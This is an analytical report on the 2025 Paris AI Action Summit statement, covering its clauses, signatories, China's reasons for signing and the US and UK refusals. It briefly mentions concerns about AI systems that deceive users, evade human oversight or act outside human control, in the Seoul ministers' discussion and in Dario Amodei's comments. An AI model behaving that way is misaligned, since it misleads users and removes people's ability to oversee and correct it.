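# China's signature of the 2025 Paris AI summit statement, which the United States and United Kingdom declined to sign

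## What the Paris statement says and who signed it

On 11 February 2025, at the end of the AI Action Summit in Paris, China and 57 other countries signed a joint statement on artificial intelligence. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The Élysée, the French president's office, issued the text as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which this report calls the Paris statement.

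France and India co-chaired the summit, the third in a series of intergovernmental AI meetings. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments focused on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control. In Seoul, they added innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety.

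France then shifted the focus away from safety. Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *France's AI Action Summit* that "action" had replaced "safety" in the summit's name, and that in practice this meant adoption. Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. The hosts' stated aims, in the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025), were wide access to safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. Access moved to the top of the list in Paris, but it was not a new theme. The governments at Bletchley had also written about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries obtain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to develop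 and use AI.

### The text, clause by clause

The statement has six numbered paragraphs and fills about two pages. A footnote to the title limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", so signing it has no bearing on military AI. The footnote is easy to miss because the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published omits all footnotes.

In the first two paragraphs, the signatories say that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies", and they favour open AI models that comply with each country's own framework. Both points leave governments a good deal of discretion. The signatories also want AI to be "human rights based" and trustworthy, and they stress the urgent need to build capacity in developing countries.

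The third paragraph begins with a nod to existing work by the United Nations, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Union, the G7 and the G20. China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi Jinping's 2023 proposal for international AI rules, is not among the items. Six priorities follow:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
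- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- reinforcing international cooperation on governance

Three pieces of work are supposed to deliver on these. The most concrete is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, meant to support shared digital resources and capacity-building projects in data, computing power, auditing and talent. Caroli wrote that the signatories agreed to launch it, but in the statement's narrower wording, "founding members" have launched it. A footnote lists nine of them (Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India), and China is not one. The other 49 countries signed a text that mentions the platform, but signing did not make them members. Italy made this distinction explicit before the summit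 in a statement annexed to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), reserving the right to decide later whether to join because too few details were available.

The signatories report that they discussed energy, a first for the summit series, and welcome an observatory at the International Energy Agency. The observatory was the agency's own project. The agency's director, Fatih Birol, told the summit it would open on 10 April, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025). The signatories also "recognize the need" for better shared knowledge of AI's effects on the labour market, which a network of observatories would provide. They do not specify who would build or pay for the network.

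The fourth paragraph has the firmest commitment in the document. The participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both under the United Nations. The UN General Assembly had already called for the two bodies in the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, so a UN member that signed in Paris was repeating an existing commitment. The same paragraph has the broadest language on rights. The signatories "underline the need for a global reflection" that covers safety, humanitarian law, human rights law, gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property, but a government can take part in that reflection without changing anything it does.

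The statement has three sentences on safety, about seventy words in all. The signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. They promise to keep addressing the risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. Caroli's remark that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents is a little too strong, but understandable. Nine months earlier, ministers had discussed models that might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, or that might evade human oversight, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for consideration before the French summit. The Paris statement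 contains no thresholds and no mention of weapons or loss of control. It also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that the Seoul ministers had wanted finished before Paris and that came out about a week before the summit. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign.

In the statement's last paragraph, the signatories "look forward to" several later meetings, including the 2025 World AI Conference, China's annual AI gathering in Shanghai.

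The statement contains few new promises. Much of it covers initiatives that some members had already launched, or points that the signatories only recognised, noted, welcomed or looked forward to. The signatories do promise to help start the two UN bodies, align their governance efforts to avoid duplication, keep working on information integrity and transparency, and follow up at later meetings. The statement sets no deadline, funding or reporting requirement for any of these promises.

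The statement also has no legal force. The Council of the European Union handled it as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"), which means that a signature creates no legal duty, no parliament has to ratify the text, and no court can enforce it. A government that signs does take on some political risk, because other governments, journalists and its own citizens can quote the statement back at it. That risk is slight because the wording is so general. It would be hard to show, for example, that a government had broken a promise to continue working on transparency.

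### How governments settled the wording

The text was almost finished before the summit opened. The clearest evidence is the EU's approval process, in which member governments had to authorise the European Commission to endorse the text on the Union's behalf. They voted by written procedure, without meeting. The vote opened on 5 February, was extended twice and closed at 19:09 on 6 February, with every delegation in favour. The next day officials circulated the text again with what they called a minor update to the title.

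The Council of the European Union's copy of the Paris statement (2025) matches the 11 February version almost word for word. It replaces the placeholder "XX countries" with "over 100 countries" and adds two footnotes. One lists the nine founding members, and the other links "multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process dating from the early 2000s.

Only one whole sentence changed between the draft and the final statement. The draft read, "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." In the final version, the signatories only take note of efforts and discussions in international forums where AI governance comes up. The working group behind the mapping brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations over seven months. Its chairs, Abhishek Singh of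 India's electronics and IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry, described the exercise in a separate *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Since 58 countries eventually signed the Paris statement, at least half of them had no part in that work, which alone would be a reason to drop the "we". An objection to the mapping itself would have led to the same edit. Neither the EU's papers nor the French ones show who asked for the change.

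The timetable limits what anyone can infer from a signature. French officials had run a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, and more than 800 people had taken part in contact groups from the summer of 2024, so some governments had months to influence the wording. By the second week of February, governments could only sign the text or decline. The published versions do not show which phrases, if any, China proposed.

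### Fifty-eight countries, or 61, or 64

The Canadian copy of the statement lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The final French list, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is identical. Press reports gave varying totals, and much of the confusion probably originated in Paris.

The Élysée's English text ends with a different list, evidently an earlier one, of 73 numbered entries. Of these, 58 are country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so they cover 57 countries. Cambodia is missing. The list then names UNESCO, the UN, the European Commission "(and the 27 member states)", and a mix of research institutes, advocacy groups and the AI firm Hugging Face. The 27 member states also have their own entries. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the whole list, including the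 duplicate Estonia entry.

HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a figure of 64, which may well come from this document. The document's first 64 entries are the countries, the UN bodies, the European Commission, the African Union Commission, the OECD and the Council of Europe.

The figure of 61 is harder to explain. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed it to the Élysée on 12 February. A day later Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two regional bodies, making 63, while CSIS used 61 for countries and regional blocs together. These cannot all be right. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported the Élysée as saying that more countries might still sign, so officials may have counted latecomers that never made the list, or someone may have taken the number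 from the 73-entry version, where the European Commission is number 61. Either way, the final list, which has 58 countries, is the one to use.

A cruder mistake is to confuse attending the summit with signing the statement. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* attributed the joint call to "around a hundred countries", which is roughly the number that had participants at the summit.

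Comparisons with the earlier summits need similar care. Commentators, including Caroli, compare the Paris total with 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul, but the Seoul figure covers only the leaders' declaration. A larger group of ministers issued a statement the following day.

| Document | Countries | Regional bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | EU |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 21 May 2024 | 10 | EU |
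| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 | EU |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission |

The Paris statement has the longest list of signatories, including China, which signed neither Seoul document. Much of the growth came from the EU, however, which was already represented at Bletchley. All 27 members signed individually in Paris, compared with six at Bletchley, so EU countries account for 21 of the 36 countries added since Bletchley. The other 15, which include South Africa, Senegal, Mexico, Kazakhstan and Thailand, are better evidence of a wider reach.

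The Bletchley and Paris lists also measure different things. The British government headed its Bletchley list "the countries represented", so the countries listed were the ones that attended. In Paris, participants came from more than 100 countries, but 58 governments signed.

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 signed in Paris. The missing six are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. The last four had also joined the Seoul ministers' statement, so their absence is notable, but it is weak evidence that they refused. A country can count towards the "over 100" because a company or university sent someone, even if no minister was there to sign. A government may also want more time. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year late. Even the British position looked unsettled for part of 11 February, when Reuters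 quoted the prime minister's spokesperson as saying that discussions were continuing. The British absence counts as a refusal because the government later explained publicly why it had not signed.

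## Why China said it signed, and whether the text bears it out

China's foreign ministry explained the signature in a single sentence the day after the summit closed. Before the summit, officials had given fuller reasons for attending. Attending and signing were separate decisions, but those reasons help explain why China was ready to sign.

### From the 2024 declaration to the signature

Nine months before the summit, China said it was willing to take part in it and in the preparations. It said so in the sixth point of a ten-point declaration on AI and global governance, which Xi Jinping and President Emmanuel Macron issued during Xi's state visit to France in May 2024, the sixtieth anniversary year of diplomatic relations. In the same point, China invited France to the 2024 World AI Conference. Kankanews published the Chinese text as *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明* (2024).

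This was a promise to attend, made before there was a statement to sign. But the two presidents had already agreed on much of what later went into the Paris statement: AI in the public interest, narrowing digital divides, help for developing countries, linguistic diversity, attention to the future of work, and cooperation through the UN.

Three days before the summit, spokesperson Lin Jian took a question about what China hoped to achieve there. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), he presented attendance as a way to carry out what Xi and Macron had agreed and to show China's "responsible attitude as a major country". He also said China aimed to build consensus for cooperation, advance the Global Digital Compact, and attract other countries to the 2025 World AI Conference. The statement was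 nearly final by then, so Chinese officials probably knew it would mention the compact and the conference.

Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo, led the delegation. *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, lists his portfolio as industry, information technology and work safety. His interest in AI is mainly industrial. On a tour of Anhui province in April 2024, he visited a robot maker, a carmaker and the AI company iFLYTEK, and called for the "deep integration of AI with manufacturing". That made him a natural choice for a summit about adoption.

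A vice minister of science and technology had led the Chinese delegation to Bletchley. Zhang ranked far higher and, unlike the vice minister, travelled as Xi's special representative. Other governments could therefore take his actions in Paris as the position of the Chinese leadership, whereas they might have read a vice minister's signature as one ministry's view. The title was also a courtesy to the host. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that Macron thanked Xi for it when he met Zhang on 10 February. Zhang's rank is weaker evidence of a change in policy, since China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, with only a vice minister there. An attendee writing for Geopolitechs found the government delegation "quite low-key".

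Zhang addressed the summit on 10 February and, according to Xinhua, called for AI for good, deeper cooperation on innovation, more inclusive development and better global governance. He also invited developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, adds an invitation to the World AI Conference. Neither account contains a specific commitment or a reason for signing the statement.

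Another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, gave the one-sentence explanation on 12 February. He told reporters that China's signing "shows our positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This explanation would have fitted almost any statement on AI governance that China chose to sign.

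### The officials' claims against the text

Guo told reporters that the summit had mentioned the World AI Conference "as an AI milestone". He was right. The copy of the statement that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists the conference as one of four "next AI milestones", along with a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO ethics forum in Thailand and the AI for Good summit. The mention was useful to a government that wanted foreign guests, though it did not endorse China's plans for the conference. Xi himself gave the keynote in July 2026, with leaders from Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand present, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). All three countries had signed the Paris statement, but there is no evidence that it drew them to Shanghai.

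The text also gives some support to Lin's hope of advancing the Global Digital Compact, because the signatories recommit to the compact's two UN bodies.

Guo's other claim is harder to confirm. It concerns *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution that China proposed and the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. In it, governments resolve to close AI divides and encourage richer countries to offer training, finance and technology "on mutually agreed terms". Fortune (2024) reported that the United States supported the resolution, and Bloomberg (2024) reported that it was a co-sponsor. Bloomberg called the non-binding text "largely symbolic".

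In the ministry's English transcript, Guo said that the summit released an outcome document, "spoke highly of China's effort" to get the resolution adopted, and mentioned the World AI Conference. Because the subject of his sentence is "The Summit", the praise could have come from speakers at the event, and Guo had just told reporters that participants praised China's approach to AI. But he placed the praise between the document's title and the World AI Conference, which the document does mention, so many listeners would have assumed that the document contained the praise too.

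The statement's signatories acknowledge "the United Nations General Assembly Resolutions" without naming any of them or the countries behind them. The phrase presumably covers the Chinese resolution, but it covers the American-led one of March 2024 equally well.

Guo could have made a better case from the statement's second paragraph. In the 2024 resolution, the General Assembly stressed "the need and urgency to narrow the disparities" and to "assist developing countries in artificial intelligence capacity-building". The Paris signatories stress "the need and urgency to narrow the inequalities", then repeat the words about developing countries exactly. Most likely, someone copied the passage from the resolution. But UN members had adopted the wording by consensus, so a French or Indian drafter looking for safe language could have picked it up as easily as a Chinese one.

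### How far the text matched Chinese policy

A wider test is to compare the Paris statement with the programme China already had. Xi proposed it in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and the foreign ministry published it as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Cao (2025) reported in *China pursues AI development benefiting all*, an article in the state-run China Daily, that observers widely saw Zhang's attendance as a way of implementing the initiative. The table compares the Paris statement's main clauses with the initiative and the 2024 UN resolution.

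| Subject | Paris statement | Earlier Chinese-sponsored texts |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Favours open models "in compliance with countries frameworks" | Initiative: share AI "under open-source terms", and obey other countries' laws when supplying it |
| Developing countries | Urgent help with capacity-building | Initiative: assistance to bridge the gap. Resolution: almost identical wording |
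| United Nations | A global dialogue and a scientific panel | Initiative: UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI |
| Military AI | Excluded | Resolution: excluded. Initiative: a "prudent and responsible attitude" |
| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | Initiative: "rights and interests of humanity". Resolution: full respect for human rights |
| Transparency | AI should be "transparent" | Initiative: explainable, predictable and traceable |

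The clause on open models suited China especially well. Chinese companies mostly favour open-source development, as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying noted in an article after the summit, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025). At a side event in Paris, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio had objected that bad actors could misuse open models. Fu replied that openness also helps people find and fix vulnerabilities sooner. The Paris statement does not warn about open models, whereas China's UN resolution had noted their "potential risks" as well as their benefits.

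The reference to national frameworks also made it easier for China to sign. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out security assessments, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). China could support open models "in compliance with" those rules without changing anything at home.

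China got less than it had asked for on the UN's role. A dialogue and a scientific panel fall well short of an institution to govern AI, and the signatories also credited the work of the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe, none of which China belongs to. The exclusion of military AI followed the practice of earlier summits, so it is not a sign of Chinese influence.

Signing the human rights language in Paris was not a new concession for China. It looks like the most awkward part of the text for China, and the phrase "human rights" does not appear in the initiative, but China had put the same language into its UN resolution seven months earlier. In that resolution, governments recall the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and call for AI "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". The Paris signatories also did not define a "human rights based" system or provide for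 anyone to check whether a government's AI met the description.

Transparency is a smaller problem. The initiative calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and a regulator could do all of that without the public learning anything. The Paris statement does not specify who should be able to see what, so China could read "transparent" as meaning open to regulators but not to the public.

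China's position also shifted slightly on the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a set of principles on development and climate finance. In its 2024 declaration with France, China had agreed only to study the pact, but in Paris it signed a text whose priorities are "in line with" the pact.

The Paris statement omits the most contentious demands in China's programme, which matters more than any of these differences. In the initiative, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Chinese officials use such language about American policy, including export controls on advanced chips. The text China signed was still compatible with its programme, and the absence of these demands helps to explain how Japan, Australia and all 27 EU members could sign it too.

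### Motives that China did not state

The Chinese government has not published its deliberations, so any further motive is an inference from timing, wording and circumstances.

The statement's vague, non-binding terms made it easy to sign, but they do not fully explain why China did so. The United States and the United Kingdom refused the same text, and the texts that China did not sign in Seoul were no more binding. Something else must have made Paris more attractive than Seoul, and one likely difference is the subject matter. At Seoul, governments committed themselves to a network of national AI safety institutes, and China was not among them, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out. In Paris the emphasis was on UN bodies and capacity-building, where China had proposals of its own.

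The relationship with France is the best-supported motive, because Chinese officials tied Zhang's attendance to Xi's agreement with Macron. China had offered to help prepare the summit, and rejecting the result would have embarrassed its host. At their meeting, Macron assured Zhang that France upholds "strategic autonomy", a phrase Beijing welcomes from Europeans because it implies some distance from Washington. The two governments built on their AI declaration again in December 2025, in the *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). This evidence doesn't prove that the relationship decided the matter, but the relationship would have given China a strong reason not to refuse.

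The contrast with Washington was useful to Chinese state media. Cao began with the American absence. *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025) contrasted the American pursuit of dominance with a China that "sees benefiting humanity as its standpoint". Guo was more restrained. When an AFP reporter asked about Vice President JD Vance's speech and the American refusal to sign, Guo restated China's opposition to "drawing lines along ideological difference" without naming the United States.

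China probably did not sign in order to create this contrast. According to the Geopolitechs attendee, Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some of the Chinese participants, who had assumed that Washington and Brussels were aligned. If officials shared that assumption, they could not have planned around a transatlantic split. A more plausible motive is an older worry, since the same attendee reported that the Chinese delegation believed the United States had long tried to shut China out of AI governance by drawing Europe to the American side. Signing alongside the EU and its members was a good way to counter that effort, whatever Washington did.

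In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-source reasoning model that shook financial markets and, according to Singer and colleagues, confirmed that China's frontier AI was globally competitive. People in Paris talked about the company constantly. Gong quoted Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who told the New York Times that DeepSeek had shown "that all countries can be part of AI". This was excellent publicity for a government that wanted to present itself as a supplier of affordable AI to poorer countries.

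DeepSeek is a poor explanation for the signature, however, because China had called for open-source AI in 2023 and promised in May 2024 to attend the summit, long before R1. The model may have made Chinese officials more confident about a policy they already had. It may also have given them a reason to appear cooperative, since DigiChina expected the sharper competition after DeepSeek's latest releases to increase opposition to Chinese participation in safety meetings.

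### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China also used the summit to try to join a discussion from which it had been largely absent. At Bletchley, Britain and the United States had announced the first AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study the risks of AI and, in those two countries, test advanced models. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among the ten members taking part, although some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had kept China out or China had no institute to send.

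On 11 February, the day of the Paris statement, Chinese researchers presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at an official side event. The association brings together eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Xue Lan of Tsinghua introduced it as China's equivalent of a safety institute, which would represent the country in dialogue with other safety institutes, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He linked the association to Xi's initiative and the side event to the 2024 declaration with France.

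The association could advise the government and give foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart. It also gave a platform to Chinese scientists who worry about catastrophic risks, such as the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. It had no apparent role in testing models or regulating companies. Singer and colleagues, writing four months later, found no dedicated staff or budget, while Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. Some members did test models, so China had the expertise, but the association itself added little capacity.

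The network's standing was also unclear. Fu wrote that it had "government support", and Singer and colleagues thought the claim credible but could not determine its exact relationship with the government. Fu justified having a network on the grounds that every interested institution could take part. The Geopolitechs attendee suspected that no single institution led on AI safety in China and that the government had not yet settled on an approach.

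Even so, the association went further on safety than the statement China signed that day. In a paper for the side event, its members proposed international agreement on "red lines", ways to curb the spread of dangerous models, and "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version is slightly weaker because it calls for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Neither the Paris statement nor the official accounts of Zhang's speech contain anything comparable.

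## Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

The two governments declined to sign the statement on the same day, so headlines tended to pair them, but Caroli wrote for CSIS that they refused "for very different reasons". Britain gave an official explanation and later repeated it. The United States gave none, so the only evidence of its reasons is a speech by the vice president and remarks by officials who spoke anonymously.

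### The American refusal

The United States gave no formal explanation for its refusal, and the Law Gazette, a magazine for lawyers in England and Wales, reported that it had declined to give one. Many journalists instead looked for reasons in the speech that Vice President JD Vance had given at the summit that morning. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, used quotations from Vance to explain why the United States had not signed.

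The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) shows what Vance covered. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and made four points:

- American AI would remain "the gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- AI must stay "free from ideological bias", and nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
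- AI policy would favour American workers, whom AI would make more productive and would not replace.

Vance's criticism of regulation focused mainly on the European Union. He attacked the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for making American companies police "so-called misinformation", and the GDPR, its privacy law, for the costs it puts on small firms. He also distrusted safety rules that large companies ask for, because they might protect those companies from competitors. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

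Vance promised that companies would build the most powerful AI systems in the United States, with chips designed and made in America. He told the other governments that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and warned that working with them "never pays off in the long-term". He compared the risk to that of buying cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment. Vance did not name China, but both Caroli and Hallam took him to mean it.

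Vance's speech is good evidence of the administration's general outlook but weaker evidence of why it refused to sign this statement. He did not mention the Paris statement in any of his four points. The statement does not mention the two EU laws he attacked or call for new regulation. Like Vance, its signatories oppose market concentration and want AI to benefit workers.

The clearest conflict is over misinformation. The signatories promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", and Vance objected to governments deciding which opinions adults may read. China's signature does not appear among the objections that reporters attributed to American officials, though Vance's warning about authoritarian regimes might suggest that the United States did not want its name next to China's. The Biden administration had already joined China in the Bletchley Declaration.

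Those reported objections relate more directly to the text, but they are harder to check. A White House official anonymously told National Public Radio that it would be "inappropriate" to sign before President Trump's AI action plan was ready (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). Vance had mentioned the same plan in his speech. This objection concerns timing and would have ruled out almost any statement that week, whatever its wording.

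Other accounts concern the statement's wording. Heise's *AI summit in Paris* cited a Politico report that the Americans objected to phrases about sustainable and inclusive AI. Caroli wrote that they "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and at references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended the summit, cited a Times report in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. The Times had reported on the first day that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

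If the Times was right, the United States got one of the three things it wanted, the omission of existential risk, though perhaps not through its own efforts. The subject was already missing from a draft dated 30 January, which the AI policy newsletter Transformer published in *Leaked* the week before the summit. The French organisers had little wish to include it, since the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The draft's language on inclusivity, sustainability and the UN went into the final statement almost unchanged, so any American request to remove it failed.

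These accounts overlap but do not independently confirm one another, because Caroli, Heise and Ó hÉigeartaigh all relied on other people's reporting. Transformer had also predicted before the summit that words such as "diversity" and "inclusivity" might put off the new administration, so some later stories may have repeated that prediction as fact. The objections to inclusivity and environmental language are still plausible, because they recur across the reports and fit the administration's known priorities. They are also compatible with the White House official's account, because a government waiting for its own plan had even less reason to sign a text it disliked.

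### The British refusal

The British government said that it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A Downing Street spokesman said that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

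Both criticisms are fair. The statement does not explain how the two UN bodies would work, and it does not mention cyberattacks or any other threat to national security. Britain's emphasis on security also matched its wider policy. Days after the summit, as Caroli noted, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Even a fair criticism of the statement may be a poor reason for refusing to sign it. Signing would have had few drawbacks for Britain, whereas refusing risked offending Macron. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. Officials never named a clause they could not accept or published wording they would have preferred.

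The British government was still giving the same explanation five months later. Lord Effingham asked about the refusal in the House of Lords on 7 July, and a minister, Twycross (2025), replied by letter on 24 July. She repeated the February wording almost exactly and added only that Britain intended to legislate on AI in a way that fitted "a broader global approach to AI security". The letter does not corroborate the explanation, because she appears to have reused the original text.

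Twycross also pointed out that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. This is the best evidence that the British refusal differed from the American one. A government that objected in principle to environmental language would be unlikely to have signed the sustainability agreement. Britain was also not boycotting the summit or avoiding French initiatives in general.

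It is harder to tell whether Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied it, saying "This isn't about the US." Asked on Sky News whether Britain was siding with the new administration, the communities minister, Alex Norris, said the government took decisions "based on what's best for the British people", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’*.

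One part of the denial is hard to believe if taken literally. The prime minister's spokesperson said that officials "were not aware of the US reasons or position", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. But the American objections were already public the day before, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Politico that Britain "was in negotiations" over the text and called the United States an "unignorable force". The spokesperson may have meant only that the US government had not formally told the British government its position.

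Heise, however, mentioned reports that London thought a joint declaration worthwhile only if the United States, as the leading AI nation, supported it. If this is true, the American refusal would have been enough to keep Britain from signing, whatever its own objections. But Heise did not identify who said this, and the claim is at best second-hand.

Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that it was unclear whether Britain objected to anything specific or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance "to work closely with our US partners". UKAI also worried that environmental commitments might conflict with the industry's need for energy, an objection the government did not make.

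It was possible to sincerely find the text too weak and also treat the American decision as a reason not to sign. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the British AI Safety Institute but no longer spoke for the government, told Transformer before the summit that the leaked draft consisted of "platitudes" and had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. He expected that signing would not be in the American administration's interest, and thought that in that case Britain "should strongly consider also declining".

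Britain most likely refused because it had real objections to the statement and the United States was not signing. The objections alone were probably too mild to justify a break with France. Without the United States, signing would have brought Britain less benefit and might have annoyed an administration that was threatening tariffs on British steel. No public document proves that Britain made this calculation.

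Other critics were concerned less with Britain's motive than with the damage to its reputation. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the country risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. Britain had started the summit series, so its refusal to sign was bound to look like a retreat. But the statement's general promise on information integrity would have added little to British policy on AI-generated misinformation, the problem that concerned Dudfield most.

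### The complaint that the statement was too weak

The statement itself disappointed many people who worried about advanced AI. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Caroli reported that the Future of Life Institute, which urged countries not to sign, found the text extremely vague and unambitious.

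The programme gave these critics more to complain about. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, companies and researchers had to present their work on safety frameworks and emerging security threats in hotels around Paris rather than at the main venue, and the organisers put the discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room. He also found little discussion at the summit of harms that AI was already causing. The new agenda therefore reduced attention to both future and present risks, rather than simply shifting it from one to the other.

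Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He expected that AI systems might match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He therefore wanted governments to move faster to keep democracies in the lead, manage security risks, and prepare for economic disruption. On security, he wanted them to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help measure how much AI systems could assist with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He also worried about systems that deceive their users or act outside human control.

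Amodei had a commercial interest in the outcome because Anthropic sells advanced AI and was already publishing a safety plan of the kind he wanted governments to oversee. He criticized the summit as a whole but, unlike the Future of Life Institute, did not ask governments to reject the Paris statement. Euronews (2025) quoted him mainly on what the next summit should cover.

His position did not fully match either side's. He agreed with Vance that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian countries and that control of the chip supply mattered, and with the British government that the discussions had neglected security. But he wanted more government oversight of AI companies, while Vance argued in Paris for less.

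Other organisations concerned with safety also disagreed about signing. The Future of Life Institute opposed signing because it considered the text weak, while Full Fact criticised Britain for staying out. At the Ada Lovelace Institute, Birtwistle questioned the British explanation, and the director, Gaia Marcus, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on earlier safety commitments and gave no tools for holding technology companies accountable.

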